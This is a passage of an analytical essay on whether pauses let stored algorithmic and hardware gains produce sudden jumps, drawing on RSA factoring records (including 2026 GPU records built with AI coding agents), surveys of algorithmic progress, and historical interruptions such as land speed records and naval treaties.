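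The previous record, a 768-bit discrete logarithm from 2016, took about 4,000 core-years of sieving on Xeon E5-2660 processors. The team had access to identical processors, so it ran its own sieving program on them and estimated the time for the full 795-bit problem. The first figure below is extrapolated from the 2016 record by multiplying the 4,000 core-years by 2.25.

| Sieving for a 795-bit discrete logarithm | Core-years |
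|---|---|
| Earlier team's software and parameters, E5-2660 | 9,000 |
| New software and parameters, E5-2660 | 3,100 |
| New software and parameters, Xeon Gold | 2,400 |

The new software and parameters thus accounted for a factor of 2.9, which the team's announcement, *795-bit factoring and discrete logarithms* (2019), rounds to three. The newer cores accounted for only another factor of 1.3. Counting core-years leaves out some hardware progress, though, because newer processors usually have more cores.

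This shows that the new software works well on the older processors, but nobody seems to have run the old software on the new ones, which would complete the comparison. The result may also overstate the gain for factoring, because the RSA-240 computation did not use one of the most useful techniques from the discrete logarithm calculation, a different way of dividing up the search for relations. Another of those techniques, batch smoothness detection, tests many candidates together by multiplying very large numbers. For RSA-240, the team found that neither this nor ordinary sieving on both polynomials was clearly better, so it used each for part of the work.

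### How much had been stored?

Some ideas had certainly existed for years before a record used them. Boudot and colleagues credit "folklore ideas" that specialists had known for some time. Batch smoothness detection dates from 2002, and RSA-240 was the first record for a general number to use it. The other technique appeared in 2006, in an estimate of how hard it would be to factor a 1,024-bit number, and Boudot and colleagues knew of no practical use before their own.

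But some of the improvements behind the threefold gain did not exist when the team began. In the announcement, the team credits improvements it implemented for these calculations and a much better version of its open-source program, CADO-NFS. Preparing for a large run gave the team a reason to improve the software.

With the computing used for RSA-768, even a threefold gain would raise the record by only about 37 bits, or a year and a half of progress at the old rate. The full factor of 4.5 would add about 50 bits, or two years. Returning to the old trend would have required roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, because Kleinjung and colleagues estimate that a 1,024-bit number is about a thousand times harder to factor than RSA-768.

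Earlier records had benefited from large increases in computing. RSA-768 was several thousand times harder to factor than the 512-bit number factored a decade before. Grace reports that the computing used for each record grew about ten-thousand-fold after 1990, and she could not tell how much of the progress was due to hardware. Kleinjung and colleagues thought a 1,024-bit number might be factored within ten years if things went well. But the number of core-years hardly grew, and software improvements couldn't make up the difference.

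Software also seems to have improved more slowly during the gap than in the 1990s. Cowie and colleagues had predicted that sieving for a 512-bit number would take about 30 times the effort of RSA-130. Three years later, RSA-155 took 8 times as much by Brent's figures, or 16 times by Lenstra's lower estimate for RSA-130. That implies software improved two- to fourfold in three years, about as much as in the decade after 2009. The method may have matured, or researchers may have had less reason to improve it when nobody was attempting a record, but we can't tell which from these rough figures.

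However, researchers could use smaller simulations to prepare for a full-sized run. Boudot and colleagues sieved small samples, generated billions of artificial relations that resembled the real ones, and built the resulting matrix to see how large it would be. For RSA-240, they did this at a hundredth of the real scale and came within 17% of the true matrix size. They could therefore reject bad settings with little computation, including settings for techniques that might help only with very large numbers. Where such simulations are possible, a ban on large runs would hide fewer of the improvements that depend on scale.

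### Why the attempts stopped

The end of the prizes in 2007 doesn't explain the gap well, because teams kept factoring RSA numbers without them. The main sieving for RSA-768 ran from August 2007 to April 2009, and Kleinjung and colleagues already described the challenge list as obsolete. The teams behind RSA-240 and RSA-250 had no prize to win either. Prizes might still have attracted more competitors.

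The growing effort each record required is a better explanation. Eight groups contributed to factoring RSA-768, and the matrix step ran on clusters in three countries. The team had to deal with unplugged network cables, failed disks and a growing collection of backup drives, and concluded that larger efforts would benefit from full-time professional supervision. The next standard key length, 1,024 bits, was out of reach. Factoring a number slightly larger than RSA-768 would have taken a great deal of work, and users of RSA would have learned little from it, since official advice was already to abandon 1,024-bit keys by the end of 2010.

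Researchers kept working on neighbouring problems. In 2012 a volunteer project factored a 320-digit number whose special form made it easier to factor. RSA-230, slightly smaller than RSA-768, was factored in 2018, as Cook mentions in a post on RSA-240.

The 2016 discrete logarithm calculation shows that lack of computing did not make the gap inevitable. It took 5,300 core-years in all. Judging by the sieving times above, RSA-240 would have needed about 1,200 core-years on the same processors with the 2019 software, or about 3,700 with software three times slower. The team could therefore probably have set a new factoring record in 2016, but chose a different problem.

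## Factoring in September 2026: two records in 16 days after a six-year gap

For six and a half years, RSA-250 was the largest RSA number anyone had factored. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260 on X. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported the result the same day and gave RSA-260's length as 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which is 34 bits longer. Unlike the records of 2019 and 2020, these two followed a large change in how the programs ran, so they are a better test of whether stored gains can appear as a sudden jump.

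### A known algorithm on graphics processors

Lu at first offered no explanation except a joke about "good old paper and pencil", so early reports guessed at his method. Scientific American presumed that he had tried random primes until one divided the number, which can't have worked because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. It also thought he had probably not used AI.

Lu's technical account, published on 9 September, contradicts both guesses. According to kjfriedo's Slovak summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the number field sieve and started from CADO-NFS, the open-source program behind RSA-240 and RSA-250. He moved the demanding parts to graphics processors (GPUs). Devin, Cognition's AI programming agent, helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation.

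The table sets Lu's computing time beside the split for RSA-240.

| Stage | RSA-260, GPU-days | Share of total | Share for RSA-240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing polynomials | 643 | 13% | 8% |
| Sieving | 3,813 | 77% | 83% |
| Solving the matrix | 467 | 9% | 9% |

The total is about 4,900 GPU-days, or 13.5 GPU-years. Lu put the equivalent cost at about $414,000, or $3.50 per GPU-hour. Each stage's share of the total is close to its share for RSA-240, so the GPUs probably sped up all three stages by similar amounts. If they had sped up only sieving, the matrix stage would have become the bottleneck. The matrix had 656 million rows, more than twice as many as RSA-240's, but the main computation still took only about two weeks.

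Lu estimates that he made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. We can check this roughly against RSA-250. RSA-260 is 2.6 times as hard by the running-time formula, and Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, told Scientific American that he expected it to take roughly three times as much computation. Sieving took 2,450 core-years for RSA-250, so at the lower figure the same method would have taken about 6,300 for RSA-260. Lu needed 10.4 GPU-years, so each GPU replaced about 600 processor cores.

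At the price Lu paid for GPUs, the work of one core-hour cost him 0.6 cents. That is a tenfold saving if a core-hour would otherwise cost about six cents, but only about 3.5-fold if it would cost two.

### RSA-896 and RSA-270

We know less about the second record. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the two prime factors, which anyone can multiply to check the result, and credits Claude, but doesn't describe the method or say how much computing it took. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

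The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* gives the same figures and adds that up to 2,048 GPUs took part. Running all of them for the full ten days would have used 56 GPU-years, so on average only about half were running. That would fit a job that uses whatever capacity is free, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes the GPUs as idle.

RSA-896 is 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260 by the formula, and it took 2.2 times as much GPU time. The difference between these ratios is too small to mean much, especially since the two teams may have used different GPUs. The second record therefore looks like a larger run of much the same kind as the first, as RSA-250 was after RSA-240.

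According to the tracking site, Lu also factored RSA-270 in November 2026, again on GPUs, and the site marks the factors as verified. This wasn't a record because RSA-270 has 895 bits, one fewer than RSA-896, although both numbers have 270 decimal digits. The separate record for numbers of a special form also rose in September, to the 385-digit number 2¹²⁷⁷ − 1.

### Above or below the trend?

At the 2009 to 2020 rate of 6.0 bits a year, the record would have reached 868 bits in September 2026. RSA-260 is six bits below that, a year behind the trend, and RSA-896 is 28 bits above it, 4.7 years ahead.

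The table repeats the calculation with the faster rate of 1999 to 2009, and with the work the formula predicts instead of bits. All four rows start from RSA-250. A minus sign means the record came late.

| Earlier trend | Growth per year | Expected by September 2026 | RSA-260 | RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2020, bits | 6.0 bits | 868 bits | −1.0 years | +4.7 years |
| 2009–2020, estimated work | 19% | 3.2 times RSA-250 | −1.2 years | +4.2 years |
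| 1999–2009, bits | 24.8 bits | about 990 bits | −5.2 years | −3.9 years |
| 1999–2009, estimated work | 133% | about 250 times RSA-250 | −5.4 years | −4.3 years |

Measuring by estimated work instead of bits changes little, because each extra bit adds about 3% to the work throughout this range. The choice of period matters far more, since RSA-896 is well ahead of the slow trend but about four years behind the fast one.

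Neither trend is a very good baseline. The slow trend rests on only three records, two of them three months apart. If we end the period at RSA-240 instead of RSA-250, the rate drops to 2.7 bits a year and RSA-896 is 18 years ahead of trend instead of 4.7. AI Impacts would be unlikely to call a discontinuity robust when it depends so much on one data point. The fast trend rests on more records, but in those years each new record also used far more computing than the one before.

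The fast trend is more relevant to the overhang argument because critics of a pause fear a return to the path from before the halt. If that path had continued from RSA-768 without a break, the record would have reached about 1,184 bits by September 2026. Even after two records in 16 days, factoring was further behind this path than in 2020. RSA-896 came 11.6 years late, compared with 7.8 years for RSA-250. Brent's curve gives a similar delay for RSA-896, since it puts a 270-digit record in early 2014.

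The 4.7-year lead over the slow trend still needs explaining, and the likeliest explanations are extra money and an invention from outside the field.

### The same test with money held constant

If Weis had used only the 13.5 GPU-years that Lu used, the record would have been about 867 bits according to the formula, almost exactly on the slow trend. The difference between a record a year late and one nearly five years early could therefore come entirely from the amount of GPU time used.

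But Lu's run was cheap compared with earlier records. The 2,700 core-years for RSA-250 would cost about $0.5 million at two cents per core-hour and $1.4 million at six cents. Lu's program would factor a number of about 867 bits for the lower amount and 906 bits for the higher. At a constant budget, then, the new programs put factoring between zero and six years ahead of the slow trend. RSA-896, which would have cost about $0.9 million at Lu's price per GPU-hour, falls within this range.

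This changes the assessment of RSA-260 more than that of RSA-896. Measured in bits, RSA-260 looks like a slightly late record, but it may reflect several years of unusually fast progress in reducing cost, which Lu used to make the run cheaper rather than to factor a larger number. Someone tracking only record sizes would have missed this progress until Weis spent more.

The record could not return to its old trend, which would have reached 1,024 bits in the spring of 2020, on any similar budget. The tracking site estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit number would take 900 GPU-years, 30 times as much work as RSA-896. That would cost about $28 million at Lu's prices. A large technology company could pay that, so the next big jump in bits may depend mostly on whether somebody wants to fund it.

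### What had been stored

Most obviously, there was unused hardware. AI companies had bought large numbers of GPUs for their own work, and no public program could run an entire record factorisation on them. This is hardware overhang in the older sense. Lu used spare or fragmented capacity that Cognition couldn't use for anything else, and regarded the computation as having no marginal cost. That slightly understates the cost, since a busy GPU draws more electricity than an idle one. Still, the $414,000 was a market value, so nobody had to approve it as an expense.

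There were also published ideas about factoring on GPUs, but they covered only part of the work. Sieving divides the small primes out of each candidate number and often leaves a smaller number, called the cofactor. The program must factor this too to find out whether the candidate is usable. Each cofactor is a small, separate job, which suits a GPU.

*ECM on Graphics Cards* (2008) proposed doing such jobs on GPUs with the elliptic-curve method, a factoring method that works well on small numbers. It cites an estimate that, for a 1,024-bit number, this step takes about as long as the sieving. By 2014, *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* had connected a working version to a leading number field sieve program. One GTX 580 graphics card could do the cofactor work for several four-core processors, while the processors did the sieving, which needs a lot of memory.

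If cofactors take half the time, eliminating that time would only double the speed. The gain might be somewhat larger in practice, because a team that can process cofactors quickly can accept more candidates and sieve less. Even so, a factor of two is well short of the tenfold saving Lu reports. He also moved the sieving and the matrix to GPUs. So the 2014 literature contained a useful part of the method, and the rest was new engineering.

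Faster GPUs must account for some of the remaining gain, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody seems to have run Lu's program on a card from 2014 or the 2014 program on a current one. The decision to leave sieving on ordinary processors in 2014 suggests that memory was an obstacle on the older cards, so Lu's program might run badly on them or not at all. In that case, better programming alone could not have produced the whole gain in 2014.

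### What released it

The best explanation for the timing is that AI agents made programming labour cheaper. Adapting a large mathematical program to a different kind of processor takes months of expert work, and factoring a slightly bigger RSA number earns nobody any money. Both record-setters used AI agents. Hardware is a weaker explanation, because AI companies had owned big GPU clusters for years before anyone used one for this purpose.

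The dates also suggest that the programming had become quick. Weis's computation took ten days and ended on 19 September, so the program must have been ready by about 9 September, the day Lu published his account. Either Weis had been preparing independently, or the adaptation took less than a week after Lu's first announcement.

The agents may not deserve all the credit. Lu and Weis both worked at AI companies, so they had free GPUs as well as good programming agents, and two records aren't enough to separate the effects. Skill also mattered. In 2019, Lu had already found a factor of a Mersenne number (a number one less than a power of two) that has more than 25 million digits. Another Cognition engineer suggested that RSA-260 had taken at least seven months. That figure comes from the same early article that was wrong about the method, but if it refers to preparation, the record took months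 of work even with AI help.

Other people were also moving factoring to GPUs. In *cuda-mpqs*, Heinrichs and Januszewski (2026) describe an open-source program that runs the older quadratic sieve entirely on GPUs. They began it as a proof of concept, tested it on RSA-110 and RSA-120 using consumer hardware, and factored the 512-bit RSA-155 on 14 July 2026. Their method is less suitable for numbers of record size, so they were not close to overtaking Lu. But three separate GPU projects in about ten weeks suggest that the field was ready to move to GPUs and that RSA-260 didn't depend on one person's idea.

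Another result from the same month shows that an old method can come into use without AI agents or GPUs. Researchers forged signatures for 1,024-bit RSA keys without factoring the keys. Schneier points out in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* that the method dates from 2007 and only the implementation is new. The forgery took 1,380 core-years over five months. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) compares this with an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years for factoring a key of that length, and reports that the team wrote its program by hand.

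This is a clearer example of a stored method than RSA-260, because the idea was complete and public for 19 years before anyone ran it at full scale. It doesn't belong in the factoring record, since forging a signature is a different task. Much the same people could have done the run in 2020, without the computers of 2026, because it used about half as many core-years as RSA-250 and Nadia Heninger worked on both.

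## Surveys of many algorithms: how smooth progress is and whether it follows hardware

In 2010 the council of scientists that advises the US president wrote that gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, trace this claim to a production-planning problem that became 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The problem appears to be the one Bixby used to compare three versions of CPLEX.

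In the published version of *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson object that nobody knows whether linear programming is typical. The same doubt applies to chess, SAT solving and factoring, because few people would write the history of a field that had made no progress. Broader surveys give a better idea of what is typical.

### Six fields with public records

Grace called her 2013 report "a collection of first glances". She took SAT solving times from competitions, the strength of chess and Go programs from rating lists and game servers, and optimisation speeds mostly from solver companies' slides. Her factoring data came from record tables, and her machine learning data from public evaluations of tasks such as speech recognition. For physics simulations, she relied on a 2004 report that apparently aimed to win support for such projects, so she warned that its examples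 were probably chosen to show progress.

She concluded that in many of these fields algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to progress as hardware. This is a loose summary of records in different units, and some fields don't fit it. Mixed-integer solvers roughly doubled in speed every year, faster than hardware improved, while accuracy in machine learning was rising ever more slowly. AI Impacts notes that the figures stop in 2013 and that machine learning has sped up since.

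The SAT data are the most detailed. The competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 produced 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems. Grace compared 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. After two years, the best solvers took 35% less time on average, or 19% less per year. The annual improvement was 9% for problems that had taken under a second and 24% for those that had taken over 100 seconds.

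Grace also reproduces a list by João Marques-Silva, who chose his problems to illustrate fast progress. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold gain, though it isn't clear what hardware he used. She therefore recommends trusting competitions over examples that people pick afterwards.

Improvement across the six fields was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years. The data are noisy, though. The annual gain in SAT solving was 13% in the first two-year interval and 36% in the second, when the organisers had also changed the computers. In a Go contest that ran until 2000, programs were given extra stones as a head start against strong young humans. The smallest head start with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't change over another three-year period. Part of this unevenness arose because the contest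 recorded progress only in steps of two stones.

### 113 problems from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid bias in choosing which algorithms to study. They looked at courses in 20 leading computer science programmes, chose 11 subfields, and took one textbook for each subfield and decade since the 1960s where one existed, for a total of 57. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into a family, and included a family if a textbook treated it as important and at least one research paper addressed it. Using more than 1,137 papers, they found 113 families, with an average of eight algorithms each.

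They count a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowers the asymptotic worst-case running time, which is how fast the number of steps grows with input size *n* on the hardest inputs. One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander proposed the problem in 1977 with a method that took about *n*³ steps. He soon reduced this to *n*², Shamos reduced it to *n* log *n*, and Kadane reached *n* in 1982. For a list of a million numbers, going from *n*³ to *n*² cut the number of steps by a factor of about a million. After 1982 nobody could lower the growth rate further, because any method has to read the whole list.

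Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even for large inputs. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a polynomial-time method replaced an exponential-time one. How algorithmic progress compares with hardware progress depends heavily on the size of the problem.

| Size of the input | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
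|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Hardware improved by roughly 32% a year on their measure, judging by the 50,000-fold total in their earlier draft. The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only when the input has about a trillion items.

Improvements were also rare. After its first algorithm, a family improved only 1.44 times on average over its whole history. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, reports that 33% of the known families improved during the 1970s but only 7% during the 2010s. At the 2010s rate, about one family in 70 would improve during a two-year pause, compared with one in 15 at the 1970s rate.

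Liu attributes much of the decline to a lack of room for improvement. For 64% of the families, the best known algorithm already matched a lower bound, a limit no algorithm can beat, and another 15% were close. Some of these limits, such as the one for comparing two DNA sequences, lost their basis when OpenAI refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Others, such as the limit for sorting by comparisons, don't depend on it. A family that has truly reached its limit can't accumulate further gains of this kind during a pause.

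Researchers may also have moved to other kinds of algorithm. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examined algorithms that accept a small error for speed. Exact algorithms that run one step at a time had their best decade in the 1970s, while approximate ones are still spreading. But approximate algorithms have brought large gains to only about a fifth of 118 problems, and the gains were nearly always either negligible or enormous.

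### Steps on paper and seconds on a machine

An asymptotic comparison ignores constant factors. Suppose an old method takes *n*² steps and a new one takes 100 × *n* × log₂ *n*. The old method is faster for inputs of up to about 1,000 items. At a million items the new one is about 500 times faster, but ignoring the factor of 100 would make it appear 50,000 times faster.

In extreme cases, an algorithm's theoretical gain has no practical benefit. For large enough tables of numbers, the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm multiplies them in fewer steps than earlier algorithms, but its constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation. To check how common this problem is, they reconstructed the constants for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found that including them hardly changed the measured gains. The remaining families may be worse,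 since the constants of complicated algorithms are harder to work out and more likely to be large.

The focus on worst cases matters more for the solvers. If the old and new algorithms both take exponential time, Sherry and Thompson record no effective improvement, reasoning that neither could finish a large problem. By this method, SAT and integer programming would show almost no progress, because clause learning and cutting planes sped up practical problems without removing the exponential worst case.

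Counting steps also leaves out memory. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, found that memory requirements had never improved in nearly 80% of 118 families. In 17% of families, programmers must choose between a faster method and one that uses less memory. Some fast methods may therefore have become usable only once machines had more memory.

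### Rare steps and smooth curves

Grace's smooth curves are compatible with Sherry and Thompson's rare, large steps. A solver combines many methods, and its developers test it on hundreds of problems, so large steps in single methods tend to average out. In Grace's SAT data, for example, the time to solve individual problems changed over two years by anything from almost nothing to almost 100%, and a few took longer, while the average time fell by about a third.

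If research continues at its old speed during a pause, the overhang for a program with many parts should grow roughly in proportion to the length of the pause. For a single algorithm, there would usually be no overhang, and very occasionally a large one.

### Why software might keep pace with hardware

In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Robin Hanson (2013) noted that hardware and algorithms seemed, from a draft of Grace's report, to improve at rates within a factor of two of each other. He found this odd because huge companies develop hardware through large, coordinated research programmes, whereas algorithms come mostly from small groups who watch and copy one another.

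*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) similarly reports that algorithmic gains in many fields are worth a doubling of computing power every one to two years, though some fields stagnate.

The match may be less remarkable than it looks, because the size of the software gain depends on the problem. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) uses the example of the Poisson equation, which physicists use for gravity and electric fields. On grids finer than 64 × 64 × 64 points, better algorithms have contributed more than hardware, and their advantage grows without limit as the grid gets finer, so the two contributions must be equal at some grid size. People also tend to test programs on problems that their machines can only just handle, which might keep the ratio of software to hardware gains within a moderate range.

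If the match does need explaining, one possible explanation is that researchers had good ideas at a steady rate that happened to be close to the rate of hardware progress. Kadane's method, for example, required insight but not a powerful computer.

In a later addition to his post, Hanson raised the possibility that many ideas may instead be scale-dependent improvements, like the invented method above with its factor of 100. Programmers would switch to these methods one after another as machines grow, and software would appear to advance in step with hardware.

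Hanson originally suggested that cheaper computing allows more experiments. There may always be plenty of decent ideas, most of them too expensive to explore. Better hardware lets researchers try more of them, and a few beat the best existing method.

Hardware and software progress might also have a common cause, such as growing investment in computing. Hanson considered whether digital technologies simply improve quickly, but pointed out that many don't.

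### If scale stops growing

The three main explanations make different predictions for a period in which machines or permitted training runs stay the same size.

| Main source of software progress | Progress while scale is fixed | A new program on an old machine | What is left to apply afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent insights | Continues at the old rate | Keeps its lead | Only what the rules kept out of use |
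| Insights that pay at larger scale | Slows, because the next methods don't yet pay | Loses much of its lead | Any methods that researchers designed in advance |
| More experiments | Slows if computing for research also stops growing | Keeps its lead | Less than usual, because researchers found less |

If experiments are the main source of algorithmic progress, progress need not stop when research computing stops growing, because researchers can still run as many experiments each year as before. They will find improvements more slowly if good ideas become harder to find, as may have happened with textbook algorithms, whose rate of improvement fell in Liu's data. A rule that capped the largest runs but let research budgets grow might barely slow experiments.

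If hardware accumulated during a pause, researchers could run experiments to test many more ideas once it ended. That would produce catch-up growth over months or years rather than a jump on the first day, because they would still have to find the improvements.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Running old and new programs on both old and new machines can test whether insights help only at scale. In SAT solving and chess, new programs kept a large part of their lead on old machines, so scale-dependent methods probably supplied only part of the progress. But these tests leave out the computing used to develop a program, so they can't distinguish insights that didn't depend on that computing from those found through experiments.

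Hanson proposed a test. Speed gains in single processors had slowed, while parallel hardware, which does many calculations at once, was still improving quickly. If hardware drives software, progress should slow for sequential algorithms and continue for parallel ones. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, finds that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones, which at first seems to support Hanson.

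The timing doesn't fit, however. Li and colleagues report that progress in parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, and Liu's figures show progress in exact algorithms slowing from the 1970s onwards. Single processors kept getting much faster until the mid-2000s, so for decades hardware sped up while the discovery of sequential algorithms slowed. This is good evidence that theoretical insights don't simply follow hardware. It is weaker evidence about programs that developers improve by trial and error. Chess engines, if anything, improved faster after gains in single-processor speed slowed, but their developers could run test games in parallel on many cores.

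An episode in Grace's report shows how hard the explanations are to separate. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, compared with about 25% for everyone else. Yann LeCun, in an email that Grace quotes, says the team used an established kind of neural network and owed its success to a very efficient program for graphics processors. This let the team train a network in about a week on one machine, and it spent eight months trying tricks and settings. An old idea had started to work well at a larger scale, and the hardware that made this scale possible also made experiments fast enough for the team to improve the idea.

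Separating these effects would require records of how much computing each team used for experiments and for its final runs. The most useful cases would be teams that gained access to larger machines while their experiment budgets stayed flat, and teams whose experiment budgets grew while the size of their largest run did not. Grace mostly measured results because inputs are harder to find, and Sherry and Thompson's count of published algorithms doesn't include research computing either.

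## Technologies interrupted by war, treaty or regulation

None of the gaps in the software records came from a ban. For instance, factoring went ten years without a record because nobody chose to do the work. An AI pause would come from outside the field, so better precedents might be technologies that a war or a law halted while their components kept improving.

### A search through several hundred graphs

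In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched two collections for such precedents. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a product's average cost and output over time. The other was AI Impacts' own set of 21 case studies of possible jumps, most of them record series. Together they gave him several hundred graphs. He looked for a clear upward trend, then a flat stretch, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Where he found that pattern, he checked whether an outside event had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

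He concluded that he knew of no good example. Many of the series did contain pauses, but similar or slower growth followed them.

Heninger was asking about hardware overhang, so his inputs were things like engines, steel and computer chips. But a stock of unused design ideas would have shown up in the same graphs, because better designs lower costs and improve records. His method was less suited to finding small recoveries, since nobody would notice a gain of a year or two by eye on a graph covering fifty years. His search is therefore stronger evidence against large, complete recoveries than against modest ones.

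### Land speed records from 1939 to 1965

Heninger's closest match was the land speed record. It rose from 134 mph in 1922 to 369 mph in August 1939, or 13.6 mph a year. The Second World War then stopped record attempts. The table compares later records with a continuation of that trend.

| Date | Record (mph) | Trend (mph) | Years behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1947 | 394 | 479 | 6 |
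| August 1963 | 407 | 695 | 21 |
| October 1964 | 537 | 711 | 13 |
| November 1965 | 601 | 726 | 9 |
| October 1997 | 763 | 1,160 | 29 |

Jet-powered cars set all the records in the table from 1963 onwards. They recovered about 12 of the 21 missing years in 27 months. Progress then slowed again, and the record never returned to its old trend.

Heninger's explanation is that a car's speed depends above all on its engine. The war stopped the contest but sped up work on jet engines, which at first went almost entirely to the armed forces. Private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. By the time car builders adopted the jet engine, others had been improving it for two decades, which makes this a partial hardware overhang.

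But the war explains only the first part of the gap. John Cobb set the 1947 record in much the same car as in 1939, with the same type of engine, and gained just 25 mph. That is less than two years of progress after an eight-year gap, so little progress had accumulated that he could use. The next 16 years without a record had other causes. Wheel-driven cars may have been close to their limit, since Donald Campbell reached only 403 mph in July 1964 with a 4,000-horsepower gas turbine. The civilian jet market may also matter less than Heninger suggests, since the engine in the first record-breaking jet car came from a fighter plane.

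The sport's rules were another obstacle. Since 1924 they had required the engine to drive the wheels, which a jet doesn't do. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the governing bodies agreed to recognise jet cars only in December 1964. By then, jet cars had raised the unofficial record to 537 mph, so although the rule may have discouraged earlier attempts, its repeal did not cause these gains.

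The gains came gradually. Michigan Public (2024) recounts how Craig Breedlove broke Cobb's record in 1963 and the half-brothers Walt and Art Arfons beat him with their own jet cars a year later. Breedlove's first record was only 13 mph faster than Cobb's. He compared steering at such speeds to driving on ice, because above about 375 mph the tyres began to slide on a film of air. Eight more records over two years raised the speed from 407 to 601 mph. The builders had a powerful engine from the start, but had to learn how to use it. Their rivalry probably also helped, since it gave them a reason to try again within days of losing the record.

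The size of the jump in the land speed record depends on the baseline, as it did for RSA-896. AI Impacts finds no discontinuity of more than ten years when the baseline is a single straight line through all the records. But the record had been rising by only 1.8 mph a year just before October 1964, and two of the early jet cars were 12 and 13 years ahead of that trend.

The First World War coincided with a second interruption in the same series. Nobody set a record between 1914 and 1922, and afterwards growth resumed at about its earlier rate, with no catch-up. But the record had hardly moved since 1906, so the war can't have been the only cause of this interruption either.

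### Optical cables and particle accelerators

Optical cables and particle accelerators look more like the predicted pattern than fast cars do. Engineers rate an optical cable by how much data it carries multiplied by how far it can carry that data. This figure rose steadily, stalled, and then climbed rapidly back to its old trend. The energy of particle accelerators has also alternated between slow and fast growth.

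Heninger excludes optical cable and accelerators because nothing outside the technology caused the pauses. Each generation of optical cable improved quickly at first, then ran into diminishing returns until engineers redesigned it. Most redesigns needed one major change. The step from the third generation to the fourth needed three changes together, so it came later and brought a larger gain. Accelerators went through a similar series of designs.

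He is right that these cases can't show what happens after a ban, but they do show that one missing part can make other improvements useless for a while. A reader replying to Heninger argued that this is normal, because every new technology has some inputs that are ready before engineers overcome the last obstacle. Gomory's cuts similarly became useful only after the software around them improved. If a pause on large AI runs delayed one necessary part of a method, the other parts could accumulate in the same way.

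Optical cables also show that a search for discontinuities can miss a catch-up. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress in the cable data, although the pause and recovery are easy to see on the graph.

### Prohibition, recombinant DNA and nuclear power

The United States banned alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. General manufacturing methods improved over those years, and other countries went on making alcohol, so American producers could have restarted with much better techniques. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban, but he did find estimates of consumption, which was lower after Prohibition than before it. That is some evidence against a sharp fall in costs, but consumption depends on many things besides the cost of production.

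Recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, stopped for a much shorter time. The US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt in 1974, and most scientists complied even though the academy had no power to enforce it. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with guidelines in 1975. Progress had little time to accumulate, and Heninger gives no measure of the field's output that could show a jump. The case is more useful as an example of how a halt can end with stricter rules than before still in place.

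Restrictions on nuclear power never fully stopped its development and were never fully lifted. Reactors were becoming cheaper to build in the United States in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Heninger points out that supporters of nuclear power think lighter regulation could cut costs about tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If they believed in overhang, he argues, they would expect costs to fall by a factor of a million, to the level the old trend would have reached by now.

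This is evidence about what people expect, and the comparison is unfair to the overhang claim. Heninger fitted the trend to just four years, 1963 to 1966, and acknowledges that it probably wouldn't have continued for so long. A reader made a better point about the same case. Engineers have designed several generations of improved reactors that hardly anyone has built, but the industry has lost much of the workforce and manufacturing capacity needed to build them. The reader expected that if the rules were relaxed, growth would be slow at first and faster once the industry had rebuilt itself.

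### Warships after the naval treaties

The main counterexample to Heninger's conclusion also came from a reader. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the leading powers' total battleship tonnage and capped each new battleship at 35,000 tons. The treaty system lapsed at the end of 1936, and within a few years the United States was building the largest fleet in history. According to figures the reader cited, the US Navy grew from 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945, a 5.8-fold increase. The number of aircraft carriers grew about eightfold, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one.

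The argument is similar to the one about jet engines. Navies built few ships under the treaties, but aircraft kept improving, and the new carriers could use all of that progress at once.

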